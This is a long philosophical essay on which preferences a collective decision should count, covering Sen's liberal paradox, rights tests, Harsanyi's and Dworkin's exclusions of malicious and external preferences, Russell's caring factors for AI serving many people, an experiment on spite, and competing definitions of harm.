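Nozick's approach gives the same result. If a right is only the freedom to choose one's own actions, the prude leaves the book alone and the lewd man reads it, although both would prefer that the prude read it instead. Gotoh and colleagues point out that later theorists who developed Nozick's idea did not claim to have removed the conflict, and that several versions of it reappear in their models. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List (2004) found another version of the conflict for republican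 freedom, which means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict can arise even if people describe the same events differently, as Mapping Ignorance reports.

### Rights that people can trade

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights when it suits them. The prude has a right not to read the book, but if he insists on it, the lewd man will read it, which the prude likes least. The prude does better to agree to read it himself if the lewd man agrees not to. Both prefer this result, and the cycle disappears because neither insists on his right.

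Sen objected that this solution always sacrifices personal rights when they conflict with the Pareto principle. Chang replies, as with the feuding neighbors, that each man has already decided for himself which of his wishes matters more. Chang also cites the political philosopher Brian Barry, who thought liberalism protects a person's private sphere from unwanted interference but not from that person's own wish to trade.

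Sen also doubted that the men would make the deal. The lewd man could not easily check that the prude was really reading, and either man might refuse on the principle that people should mind their own business. Chang regards the first problem as merely practical. As for the second, a man who refuses on principle does not prefer the deal, all things considered, so refusing does not violate the Pareto principle. Sen answered that both might still be happier with the deal. But if the Pareto principle concerned happiness rather than preference, it could favor imposing a benefit that someone would rather decline, and Chang sees little moral force in that.

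Chang's defense is convincing for two people with one book, where neither has much power over the other. But suppose the thousand people in the prejudiced town offered to pay the ten to leave. If money is worth the same to everyone, each of the thousand could give up 0.6 of the 1 unit they stand to gain, which would pay each of the ten 60 for a loss of 50. Everyone would be better off and nobody would violate a right, so the thousand could get their way through trade even if no official counted their prejudice.

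The price also depends on how the thousand treat the ten beforehand. If they refuse to speak to the ten or serve them in their shops, each of the ten might lose only 20 by leaving, and an offer of 21 would be enough. If the list of rights does not include a right to friendly neighbors or to service in a shop, the ten have given up their homes for little without anyone violating their rights.

Alienable rights therefore require an account of when consent is voluntary. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (2007), complains that economists rely on free contract but rarely discuss what makes a choice voluntary. He uses only Paretian considerations to look for general rules about when society may override contracts. Another approach is to make some rights inalienable. Block, in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, quotes the legal scholar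 Randy Barnett's definition of an inalienable right as one that the holder's consent is not enough to extinguish or transfer. An inalienable right to remain would protect the ten from a contract made under pressure, but it would also undo the deal for anyone who was glad to take the money and move.

### Agreeing on the list

The rights test gives full weight to a preference for causing serious harm if the harm violates no right. Suppose a council has one allotment left. A woman needs it to grow food, and her former husband wants it only to keep it from her. Neither has a right to it, so the test counts his spiteful preference in full. It also counts her loss, just as it counts the sleep the nurse loses because of the night market. A stricter version, which counted objections in favor of a restriction only if they rested on a right, would leave out the nurse's lost sleep unless he had a right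 to quiet. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros argues in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* that neither harm nor sovereignty provides a valid limit on the criminal law, though each contains part of the truth.

People also disagree about what rights they have. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker in a place with no settled rule about smoking. Under the test, the non-smoker's wish to stop the smoker does not count if the smoker has a right to smoke, and the smoker's wish to light up does not count if the non-smoker has a right to clean air. Whoever lists the rights therefore settles the dispute before anyone counts preferences. Gotoh and colleagues also quote the economist M. J. Farrell, who expected the line between private and social choices to remain a major political issue.

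Gotoh and colleagues suggest that society choose its system of rights by aggregating people's rankings of outcomes paired with the procedures that produce them. They work out when such a method can guarantee everyone freedom in purely personal matters. Outside those matters, bigots would also have preferences about rights, and might favor a system that gave a minority fewer. The council would need to filter those preferences before it had a list of rights to base the filter on.

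Defenders of the test reply that nobody has to work out every right anew, because many are already public and codified. For example, in *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), which the casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reprints, a man had surveyed someone else's unfenced land without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The North Carolina court held that every unauthorized entry is a trespass, even if it does no damage. A council can therefore discount the napper's wish without a theory of harm, and outsiders can look up the rule and check whether the council applied it correctly.

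This advantage is smaller where the law is unsettled. Protesters and advertisers now project messages onto buildings without the owners' consent. One projection put "Believe Women" on a New York electronics store. *Property and Projection*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that two courts refused to help the owners because light is intangible and the projections caused no economic harm to the property. It argues that property law can and should do more. The courts used harm to decide how far the owners' rights extended, so replacing a harm test with a rights test would not avoid the dispute about harm in these cases.

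More seriously, a majority can write its prejudices into law. In Devlin's day, a test based on legal rights would have counted the English public's wish to keep sex between men illegal, because satisfying that wish violated no legal right. Williams's majority could likewise repeal the minority's right to live in the town and then count the votes for expulsion. A constitution that is hard to amend makes this more difficult, but only if it already protects the minority.

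Moral rights would protect people even where the law does not, but someone has to say what they are. *Utilitarianism and human rights* (Gibbard, 1984) lists some that are easy to name: freedom from slavery, cruelty, arbitrary execution and arbitrary imprisonment, and freedom of religion and expression. Gibbard described their universal recognition as a hope, at a time when only a minority of the world's people lived in liberal democracies. A council could use such a short list to ignore a sadist's wish to torture someone, but it would need a much longer and more disputed list to decide between the smoker and the non-smoker.

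## Tests based on ill will and on preferences about other people's lives

A man might want an allotment only to keep it from his former wife. The rights test gives his wish full weight, because she has no right to the allotment. Two other tests would discount the wish because of its motive or content, whatever its effects. Harsanyi's test excludes preferences that express ill will. Dworkin's is broader and excludes any preference about what other people should get.

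### Harsanyi's argument from goodwill

In an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi argued that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person. He allowed one correction, much like Hare's, for ignorance, careless reasoning and strong emotion, but it does not rule out the preferences of a calm and well-informed sadist.

Harsanyi therefore also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they survive the correction. He thought that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of malice. The sadist still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", so only his other preferences count.

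Smart, whom Harsanyi cites as taking the contrary view, could reply that goodwill toward everyone means counting the sadist's pleasure and then letting the victim's pain outweigh it. To answer him, Harsanyi must also claim that goodwill toward the victim limits what the sadist can ask of us. Many people will accept that claim, but it is a moral judgment about the sadist's wish and doesn't follow from goodwill alone.

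Harsanyi also listed the feelings he excluded but did not define them. In a footnote, he described the exclusion as a special case of disregarding illegitimate interests, an idea he took from the German philosopher Leonard Nelson. He admitted that Nelson had no clear criterion for deciding which interests were illegitimate. Without one, it is hard to know whether to count the preference of a crime victim who resents the offender and wants him in prison. It is also unclear whether the list covers the feelings of the majority in Williams's town if they would be happy for the minority to prosper somewhere else.

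### Dworkin's external preferences

According to Chang, Dworkin's test distinguishes a personal preference, which is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference, which is about the goods and opportunities that others get. Dworkin's example was a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant who favors the policy because it improves his own chances has a personal preference, while one who favors it out of contempt for black people has an external one. The test does not depend on hostility, so moral disapproval of other people's contraception or pornography is also external, as is a kind wish for someone else to do well.

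Suppose segregating a school would move ten places from black applicants to white ones, and each place is worth 10 units to whoever gets it. The applicants' personal preferences cancel out, at 100 units on each side. Another 200 white residents, who will never apply, each favor segregation by 0.5 units. If the school counts their preferences too, the total is 200 units for segregation and 100 against.

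Dworkin called this a form of double counting. He thought utilitarianism was attractive because it treats everyone's wishes as equally important. If external preferences determine the outcome, the black applicants lose partly because other people have little respect for them, not only because others want the same places. He concluded that the only defensible form of utilitarianism would ignore external preferences.

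Hart replied that leaving these preferences out is undercounting, since it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker similarly called it "half counting". They have a point, because each of the 200 residents is counted only once. Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument. Chang, who adopts Dworkin's distinction, agrees that the phrase persuades only those who already think these preferences should not count.

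Hart and Baker think equality requires giving the same weight to everything each person wants. Dworkin thinks it also requires that nobody's chances depend on how much other people like them. Neither idea follows from adding up utilities, so utilitarianism alone can't settle the dispute.

Dworkin tried again with the example of a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jewish. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences weigh the same, so they must consider the Nazi's theory false and, Dworkin argued, cannot stay neutral toward a preference based on it. But a utilitarian can think someone is wrong, try to change his mind and still count his preferences. Kaplow and Shavell, for example, reject fairness as a principle but count people's taste for it. Chang adds that Dworkin's argument would exclude preferences based on any rival theory, including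 Rawls's egalitarian one. Chang still finds it awkward for utilitarians to sacrifice some people's interests to views that utilitarians consider false, just because those views are popular.

Baker proposed a narrower rule, excluding only external preferences that deny people's equal worth. Most wishes that are kind or political would still count, but someone would have to judge which preferences deny equal worth.

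The distinction between personal and external preferences is also less clear than it looks. Chang points out that Dworkin never said what counts as a "good". If seeing one's wishes for other people come true is a good, every external preference is also a personal one. Chang suggests that Dworkin may have meant only the holder's own sensory or physical experiences. Even then, the majority in Williams's town could say that their preference is about their own experience, because they dislike the sight of the minority.

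### Caring factors

Harsanyi's exclusion has also entered the debate about how AI systems should serve many people at once. The computer scientist Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines a robot that maximizes the total utility of the people it helps. He divides each person's utility into two parts. One is intrinsic well-being, meaning qualities of the person's own life such as warmth, food and safety. The other is a caring factor multiplied by someone else's intrinsic well-being. For two people, Alice and Bob, with well-being wA and wB:

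- Alice's utility = wA + CAB × wB
- Bob's utility = wB + CBA × wA

CAB is how much Alice cares about Bob. If it is positive, she is glad when he does well, and if it is zero, she is selfish. If it is negative, she gains from his losses even when her own life stays the same, which Russell calls negative altruism.

The robot maximizes the sum, (1 + CBA) × wA + (1 + CAB) × wB. Bob's well-being therefore has a weight of 1 for himself plus Alice's caring factor toward him. With more people, his weight is 1 plus the sum of everyone else's caring factors toward him.

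Suppose 200 people each have a caring factor of −0.01 toward Bob. None of them would give up more than a hundredth of a unit of their own well-being to lower his by one unit. But together their factors add up to −2, so Bob's weight is −1. The robot would treat any improvement in his life as a loss and would make him worse off even if nobody else's life got better. With 100 such people, his weight would be zero.

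Russell thinks it reasonable for designers to put a cautious "thumb on the scales" against negative altruism. If they have the robot ignore all negative caring factors, Bob's weight returns to 1. The robot then no longer discounts his well-being because others wish him ill, but it can still favor people who are more popular. Suppose 200 people have a caring factor of 0.01 toward Dana, and the robot can raise either Bob's well-being by 5 units or Dana's by 2.

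| Rule | Bob's weight | Dana's weight | Helping Bob | Helping Dana | Robot helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every preference | −1 | 3 | −5 | 6 | Dana |
| Ignore ill will | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | Dana |
| Ignore all external preferences | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | Bob |

In the second row, Bob loses even though he would benefit more and no ill will is counted. The outcome depends on other people's affection, which is what Dworkin objected to.

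Kind people can also lose out. If Bob has a caring factor of 0.5 toward Alice and she has none toward him, her well-being has a weight of 1.5 and his a weight of 1. Russell replies that Bob would be content with this and would resist attempts to move resources from Alice to him, as he might if Alice were his newborn daughter. Dworkin's filter would give them equal weight, but only by overriding what Bob wants.

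### Envy, pride and positional goods

Russell believes negative altruism comes less from sadism than from envy and from pride, by which he means pleasure in being better off than someone else. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children.

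Suppose Alice has an envy coefficient E and a pride coefficient P, both applied to the difference between her well-being and Bob's. In Russell's simplified formula, her utility becomes:

(1 + E + P) × wA + (CAB − E − P) × wB

Envy and pride reduce the weight she gives to Bob's well-being, just as sadism would. If she cares about him at 0.3 but has envy and pride of 0.2 each, the weight is −0.1, so she is better off when he suffers.

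Russell is nonetheless reluctant to ignore envy and pride, because they are widespread and people may need them, or at least related feelings such as self-respect, for their self-esteem. Many things people want are what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods, which are valued partly for being scarce or better than what others have. Russell's examples include cars, houses, degrees and Olympic medals. A runner who wants a gold medal wants everyone else to finish behind her, and a filter that removed that preference would remove much of what she wants from the race.

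It can also be impossible to tell envy from weak caring. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.32, an envy coefficient of 0.2 and no pride. Her utility is 1.2 × wA + 0.12 × wB, which equals 1.2 × (wA + 0.1 × wB), so she will make the same choices as someone with a caring factor of 0.1 and no envy. A filter that removed envy would leave a caring factor of 0.32 for Alice and 0.1 for the other person, so a robot that learned only from their choices could not apply it.

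Russell also discusses revenge, which is malicious but helps discourage bad behavior. He suggests replacing it with a policy that weighs the harm to the offender against the benefit of deterring others. That would answer the question about the crime victim, whose wish for safety would count even if their resentment did not.

In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists the preferences of evil people and positional goods among the open problems for AI that serves more than one person. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected, instead of treating the sum of preferences as the goal. A robot would then have no direct reason to satisfy spite, but spiteful people would presumably take part in the negotiations.

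### How common is spite?

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis estimated how people weigh a stranger's gains against their own. For course credit, 73 undergraduates played an online game in groups of four to eight. In each round, a player had eight seconds to choose between two ways of giving points to themselves and another player. For example, one option might give the chooser 4 points and the other player 1, while the alternative gave both 3. The points varied at random between 1 and 5, and each player made about 60 choices.

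The researchers fitted a formula to each player's choices, with separate weights for the player's own points, the other player's points, being behind and being ahead. This partly solves the problem of telling envy from weak caring, because envy in the formula affects choices only when the player is behind.

A third of the players put a negative weight on the other player's points, which Stanley and colleagues interpret as spite or sadism. They say this share is well above earlier estimates, and suggest that earlier formulas could not detect negative weights.

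The result is weaker evidence of malice than it sounds. It includes everyone whose estimate fell even slightly below zero, and the average was only 0.047, so many players were probably close to zero. When the researchers tested their method on simulated players with known weights, it underestimated this weight by about 0.05 on average, which is as large as the average reported for the real players. Some mildly kind players may therefore have been classified as spiteful. The reported figure of 33.33% also can't be exact for 73 people.

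A player with a slightly negative weight might still give points to someone who had fewer, because players on average disliked being ahead, with a weight of 0.26. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that players also had a strategic reason to punish each other, since they could meet again. The average weight on being behind, which they call envy, was only 0.015. That gives little support to Russell's view that envy is the main source of negative altruism, although anonymous students playing for points have little status to compete over.

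The average weight on the other player's points was positive, so a typical stranger would still have a weight above 1 in Russell's sum. The danger is greatest for people whom most others dislike, and this experiment did not measure how common such people are.

Human spite could also affect an AI system's own motives. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that developers could filter out human feedback that might select for spite during training. The purpose of this input filter would be to stop the AI system from becoming spiteful, not to decide whose wishes it should satisfy.

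### Three wishes compared with a harm test

Harm tests and motive tests often give different results. The table compares their results for three wishes, using the exclusion reading of the harm principle and Feinberg's definition of harm as a wrongful setback.

| Wish | Harsanyi's test | Dworkin's test | Harm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a rival to lose a fair contest | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
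| To dump waste, without malice | Counted | Counted | Excluded |
| For one's own group to do well | Counted | Excluded | Counted |

Suppose a town votes on the best cake at its fair, and one resident votes against a baker only because he would enjoy seeing her lose. Losing fairly doesn't wrong her, so the harm test counts his vote. Harsanyi and Dworkin would exclude it, but the organizers would first have to find out why he voted that way, and he could say he preferred the other cake. Stanley and colleagues needed dozens of choices from each player to estimate motives, and some of the estimates were still unreliable. Outsiders can check a claim about polluted water much more easily than a claim about spite.

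The builder at the night market wants a cheap place to dump his waste. His preference is personal and free of malice, so it passes both motive tests. The tests do exclude the landlord's contempt for the shoppers, which the harm test counted. The nurse's 3 units and the builder's 2 make a total of 5 for a ban, so the market opens because it is worth 6. But if dumping were worth 4 units to the builder, the total would be 7, and the council would ban the market to satisfy his wish to pollute.

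The third wish involves no malice. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but even more pleased when white people do. Dworkin would exclude this partiality, while Harsanyi counted altruism toward family, friends and other associates as part of a person's own preferences. Counting such altruism seems harmless in a single family. But suppose a town has 900 people in one group and 100 in another, and everyone has a caring factor of 0.01 toward each other member of their own group and zero toward everyone else. Each person in the larger group then has a weight of 9.99, and each person in the smaller group 1.99. The council would build a clinic for the larger group unless a clinic for the smaller group would do about five times as much good.

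Dworkin's test would give everyone in the town a weight of 1 but also exclude a mother's wish for her son to get well and a city dweller's wish to save a forest she will never visit. A council that wanted to keep those wishes could combine the harm test with Harsanyi's. Together, the two tests would exclude the builder's wish and the landlord's. But the larger group would keep its fivefold advantage, because nobody in it wishes the others ill and the smaller group has no right to the clinic.

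## What counts as harm

Polluted water is an easy case for a harm test because hardly anyone would deny it is a harm. But nearly every collective decision disappoints someone or leaves someone worse off, so the test is useful only if it can separate harms from the other losses people complain about.

### Harm as any frustrated desire

Hare defines harm most widely, as the frustration of a desire. C. L. Ten explains on The Victorian Web that Hare used "desire" for anything a person would try to do, get or keep if other things were equal.

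Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a library. Sixty residents want the pool and 40 want the library. On Hare's definition, building the pool harms 40 people and building the library harms 60. If the council followed the exclusion reading of Mill's principle, which drops every preference whose satisfaction would harm others, it would have to drop all 100 preferences. It could count only preferences that nobody opposed, which don't need to be aggregated.

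The admission reading fails in the opposite way, because it admits every objection. If some residents want the pool closed on Sundays because they disapprove of Sunday swimming, then on this reading each swimmer harms them by frustrating that desire.

Classical utilitarians care about experiences, so they would count a frustrated desire as a harm only if the person feels the frustration. On that view, frustrating someone's desire can't harm them if they are dead or never find out. This hardly helps the council, because everyone in town can see which building went up.

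Ten considers another definition a utilitarian might prefer, on which conduct is harmful only if it causes more pain than pleasure overall. If the pool gives more pleasure than pain, it harms nobody, including those who wanted the library. But the council would then have to add up all the pleasure and pain before it knew what to leave out of the sum. Mill, by contrast, asked about harm before he considered the general welfare.

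Ten's own reconstruction of Mill starts from the rules that any society needs to survive, such as those against violence, theft and breaking promises. Harming someone means injuring them physically or breaking one of these rules. But although a society needs some property rules, it doesn't need any particular set of them. A tenant evicted under a harsh law can therefore say that the law itself is harmful, because the society could have survived just as well under a kinder one. Ten thinks Mill would have looked for the set of rules with the best consequences. That answer is reasonable in philosophy, but a council can't compare whole systems of property law every time someone complains about the rent.

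### Setbacks and wrongs

Feinberg defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. The setback must affect something the person has a real stake in, such as health, income or reputation, and not just a passing wish. It must also wrong the person, which roughly means that it violates their rights.

Either part can occur without the other. A frost that kills a farmer's crop sets back the farmer's interests but wrongs nobody. Feinberg accepted that an earthquake or a plague can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but held that only human beings can "invade" an interest. Someone who promises to sell a friend some shares, then breaks the promise the day before the shares become worthless, has wronged the friend but left the friend better off.

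The second part of the definition matters most for people who lose out in ordinary life. When one of 200 applicants gets a job, the other 199 go without it, and some of them may have needed the money badly. A baker who sells better bread may put an older bakery out of business. A critic's honest review may end a novelist's career. These people lose more than the nurse would from one bad night's sleep, so a rule cannot exempt their losses as trivial.

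Mill discussed such losses in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. He admitted that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment and wasted effort. But he thought humanity is better off if people pursue their aims without being deterred by these losses, so society gives the losers no legal or moral right to be spared them. It should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. He defended free trade separately, on the ground that competition generally serves buyers better than regulation.

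The loser's setback can be exactly the same whether or not anyone has done wrong:

| Loss | Not a harm if | A harm if |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant misses out on a job | The winner was better qualified | The winner forged a reference |
| A bakery closes | A rival sold better bread | A rival burned it down |
| A novelist loses her readers | A critic honestly disliked the book | A critic falsely accused her of plagiarism |

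In each row, the word "wrongful" does all the exempting, since the loss of income or readers is the same in both columns.

One could instead call all these losses harms and argue that competition is still justified. In a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2015), Capaldi says that competition always causes harm in some sense, so we have to show that the good consequences of a free market usually outweigh the bad. Another contributor gives the example of a meat eater who becomes a vegetarian and takes business away from the local butcher.

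The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose the vegetarian values her new diet at 5 units and the butcher loses 8 units without her business. If his loss is a harm, then under the admission reading the council can count his wish to make her go on buying meat, which outweighs her preference by 8 to 5. Capaldi would presumably reply that a market in which people can choose what they buy does far more good than that in the long run. He may be right, but her freedom to choose her dinner then depends on whether the council calculates this correctly. On Feinberg's definition, the butcher's loss is not a harm because he has no right to her business, so the council does not count his wish.

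### Who decides what is wrongful

Feinberg's definition works only for someone who already knows what rights people have. The council can ignore the butcher because it believes that customers may shop where they like. If everyone accepted that butchers were entitled to their customers, the vegetarian's new diet would be a harm under the same definition.

The philosopher Joseph Raz accepted this dependence, calling harm a normative concept that gets its specific meaning from the moral theory around it. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, argues that if this is right, the principle explains almost nothing. Suppose someone says that the state should prohibit an act because it is harmful, and that it is harmful because it denies people something they are due under a certain theory of justice. That theory already explains what is wrong with the act, so calling it harmful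 adds nothing.

Raz used the harm principle to defend a state that encourages people to live well. He argued that the government has a duty to give people valuable options and that failing in this duty would harm them, so fulfilling it respects the principle. Tahzib shows that the same reasoning would justify laws requiring seat belts, although Mill's principle famously rules out coercing people for their own good. It would even justify an inquisition, if the government had a duty to save people from eternal damnation. Tahzib suggests excluding such cases by allowing only minimally plausible moral theories, but someone has to judge which theories those are.

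In *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, the legal scholar Smith (2004) wants to retire the harm principle from public debate because it gives advocates an "illicit rhetorical advantage". Feinberg conceded, in a passage Tahzib quotes, that without further criteria the principle is "a mere empty receptacle".

This is a serious problem for using the definition against prejudice. The majority in Williams's town may believe that it has a right to live among people like themselves. If it has that right, the minority's presence wrongs the majority, and the wish to expel the minority is based on harm. The definition protects the minority only if whoever applies it has already rejected the supposed right.

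The definition can still be useful, because people who disagree about justice in general mostly agree that forgery, arson and deliberate lies about a rival are wrong, and the law defines these wrongs in some detail. A council can rely on that agreement without settling whether the rich owe the poor more than they now pay. The definition is much less useful for complaints about rent, wages or who may live where, because in those disputes people disagree about the rights themselves.

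Edwards thinks Feinberg didn't need to include wrongness in his definition of harm. Feinberg could have used a plainer definition and added a separate principle that the law may prohibit an act only if doing so prevents violations of people's moral entitlements. A council that took this approach would have to find both what someone lost and whether the loss violated an entitlement. Outsiders could check the first finding against evidence and openly dispute the second. The council would still be making a moral judgment, but it would have to state that judgment explicitly instead of just calling the loss a "harm".

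### Worse off than what?

Even the simpler judgment that someone is worse off requires something to compare their situation with. Edwards gives the example of a doctor who maliciously administers a drug that prolongs a patient's fever. Suppose the patient's well-being is 4 with the fever and would have risen to 9 without the drug. In one version, a second doctor is waiting to poison the patient if the first does nothing, which would reduce the patient's well-being to 1.

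| Baseline | Well-being at the baseline | Well-being with the drug | Did the first doctor harm the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the drug | 4 | 4 | No |
| Without the drug, if nobody else interferes | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| Without the drug, if the second doctor is waiting | 1 | 4 | No |
| What the patient is entitled to | 9 | 4 | Yes |

Almost everyone would say the first doctor harmed the patient, whether or not a second doctor was waiting. The baseline that reliably gives this answer is what the patient was entitled to, which again requires a moral judgment. Edwards mentions a repair by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who compares the patient's position with the one the drug itself prevented. The drug prevented a recovery, not a poisoning, so on her view the first doctor harmed the patient.

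In *The harm principle*, Holtug (2002) examines several such accounts and argues that none makes the principle plausible. He rejects the first baseline in the table because of cases like the prolonged fever. He also rejects comparison with what is normal for human beings, because then making a very fortunate person worse off would count as harm only if it brought them below the norm.

He objects that asking what would otherwise have happened makes too many things harmful. If I could give a stranger a Caribbean cruise and don't, the stranger is worse off than if I had, so coercing me to pay for the cruise would prevent harm. For a council adding up preferences, this brings back much of the trouble with Hare's definition, because the 40 people who wanted a library are also worse off without one.

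Holtug considers a repair that treats a loss as a harm only if the lost benefit would have come from someone other than the person who caused the loss. If a mother sends her daughter a cruise ticket, a stranger who destroys it harms the daughter, but a stranger who merely refuses to buy her a ticket does not. This matches most people's reactions to these cases, but it fails in others. A man who persuades the mother to give the money to Oxfam instead would count as harming the daughter. A doctor who refuses, for no reason, to give a dying patient antibiotics would not count as harming the patient, because the benefit would have come from the doctor.

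Perhaps only some losses count as harm. Feinberg's interests depend on a person's more basic goals, such as raising a family or writing novels, so missing a cruise would not normally set them back. Holtug objects with the case of a bored woman who fires stones from a slingshot at the legs of people in the street. The pain is sharp but brief and doesn't keep anyone from raising a family, yet the state may surely stop her.

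Holtug then turns to accounts of harm that include a moral judgment, and mainly criticizes Raz's claim that people can be harmed by being worse off than they are entitled to be. Suppose we use the harm principle to decide whether the state may tax the rich to pay for poor people's health care. We first need to know whether the poor are entitled to that care, which depends partly on how their need compares with what the rich would lose. A libertarian and Raz would give different answers. If we had a theory of justice detailed enough to settle their disagreement, we could also use it to decide whether the tax is permissible, so Holtug argues that we would no longer need the harm principle.

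Holtug's argument is stronger against the harm principle as a basic moral truth than as a working rule. He leaves open whether officials might get better results overall by following some version of the principle than by judging each case afresh, though he expects any such role to be limited. A filter on preferences is a working rule like this. Its defenders can accept that it misclassifies the woman with the slingshot, as long as it makes fewer serious mistakes than officials would make without it. But they would need evidence that it does, which they can't get from a philosophical argument about definitions.

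### Doing without a complete definition

In 2022 the philosopher Anna Folland replied to Holtug and other critics that the harm principle does not need a complete theory of harm. Each counterexample gets a bad result by combining the principle with a particular account of harm, but the fault may lie with the account. It is hard to believe that we harm a stranger by not buying a cruise, even before anyone uses that idea to justify coercion.

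Folland also notes that the principle states only a necessary condition for justified coercion. Someone who thought that withholding the cruise was harmful could therefore accept the principle and still oppose forcing people to pay for cruises, because it would be a poor use of the state's resources. Folland finds a better counterexample in a robber whose accomplice would have committed the same robbery if the robber had not. The victim is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, so an account that defines harm by that comparison implies that the robber did not harm her.

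We know this is wrong without having a better theory. Folland argues that philosophers agree about many cases and revise their theories to fit those cases. Nobody has a flawless theory of knowledge or prevention either, and we don't give up every principle that mentions them. McLeod and colleagues agree that demanding a complete theory would be unreasonable, but they think we learn little from the principle unless we have some systematic way of separating harmful from harmless conduct.

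Folland suggests that where people disagree about whether something is harmful, they will often disagree about whether the state may intervene, and that this supports the harm principle by showing that harm matters to people's judgments about coercion. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to have refuted the principle. It is less clear that it helps a council, which has to decide those disputed cases too and can't use the principle to settle them.

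Edwards also defends harm principles by pointing out how many there are. Some make harm a necessary condition for a prohibition, while others, including Feinberg's, make it one good reason among several. Some apply to the conduct itself, others to the effects of prohibiting it, and others to the lawmaker's purpose. An objection may defeat one of these principles without defeating the others. For example, the woman with the slingshot is a problem for those who think only harm can justify coercion, but much less of a problem for Feinberg, who can also appeal to the offense principle.

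Edwards defends laws against harmless trespass by appealing to the effects of prohibiting it. He makes the same argument for the English law of battery, which covers all physical contact that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't ordinarily expect, even though much of that contact does no harm.

The distinction between an act and the effects of prohibiting it also matters for a filter. Suppose a commuter wants a rule against strangers touching her hair on the train. If the council asks whether each touch harms her, it may have to ignore her preference. If it asks whether the rule would prevent harm, it can count her preference, because some of the people the rule would stop might otherwise go on to do harm. The second question gives the more sensible result here, but answering it requires a forecast, and a council that wants to count a preference can usually find a forecast to support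 doing so. Edwards does not claim to answer Holtug's argument about baselines, and distinguishing between harm principles doesn't answer it, since they all rely on some notion of harm.

### Harm as damage to what people need

McLeod and colleagues try to define harm without relying on desires or rights. They begin with needs, which they distinguish from desires in two ways. We can be wrong about what we need, and we can't get rid of a basic need by deciding not to have it. For example, someone on a hunger strike still needs food.

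They say an act harms a living thing if it causes or prolongs damage to it, or conditions around it, that make it less able to meet its needs. A broken tooth harms a jaguar, and so does captivity, even if the zoo feeds it well, because it can no longer hunt.

This account handles several of the earlier cases. The doctor who prolongs a fever harms the patient, whether or not a poisoner is waiting, because the definition doesn't compare the patient's condition with any alternative. Refusing to buy a stranger a cruise isn't harm, because it damages nobody's ability to meet a need. The account also covers Folland's example of someone who contaminates a city's water, leaving healthy, prosperous people slightly less healthy but still well off. It also has a practical advantage, since McLeod and colleagues think it is easier to fake offense convincingly than to fake harm.

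The account handles competition less well. The older baker may have no other trade and no savings, so the rival who ruins him could well create conditions that interfere with his ability to meet his needs. By contrast, a thief who takes a small part of a billionaire's fortune does not seem to affect the billionaire's ability to meet any need. So the account may treat fair competition as harmful and theft as harmless, because it judges losses by how much they affect a person's basic abilities, not by whether anyone acted unfairly.

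McLeod and colleagues can accept this because they also let the state protect rights, and they mention vandalism as a wrong that need not be a harm. But a council that adopted their definition would need a list of rights to exempt the successful baker and stop the thief. Considering needs would give the council a firmer way to decide which losses are serious, but it would still have to decide which are wrongful.

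### How the word stretches

The legal scholar Harcourt (1999) argues in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* that people also use the word "harm" inconsistently in practice, which makes philosophers' difficulties with defining it matter more. In the 1960s, liberals such as Hart used the harm principle to oppose laws based on morality. By the 1990s, supporters of such laws were also arguing from harm.

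In November 1998, 14 Chicago neighborhoods voted to close their liquor stores, bars and lounges. Mayor Richard Daley said people were voting for their home values, their children and their quality of life, whereas supporters of an earlier temperance movement might have called drinking a sin. New York's mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, defended a crackdown on minor disorder by arguing that such disorder led to serious crime. Officials who wanted to close gay bathhouses in the 1980s pointed to the spread of AIDS. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued for restricting pornography because it harms women, not because it is indecent.

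Their opponents also argued from harm. Campaigners who had once called marijuana use a victimless crime began to emphasize the harm done by the war on drugs. When a federal appeals court struck down an Indianapolis ordinance based on MacKinnon's proposals, Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that pornography harms women, but held that this only showed its power as speech, which the Constitution protects.

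Harcourt concludes that the principle is "collapsing under the weight of its own success". It was meant to rule out some proposals at the outset because the conduct they targeted harmed nobody. Once both sides can point to a nontrivial harm, the dispute is about which harms are greater, and the principle provides no way to compare them.

Harcourt's evidence consists of prominent examples, so it doesn't show how often people argue this way, and some of the alleged harms may not have been real. Bathhouses could spread a fatal disease, but a mayor's speech was not enough evidence that graffiti leads to murder. A council could demand better evidence before it counted a preference. Harcourt's complaint that the principle can't compare harms is also less worrying for preference aggregation, which already compares admitted preferences by adding up their strengths.

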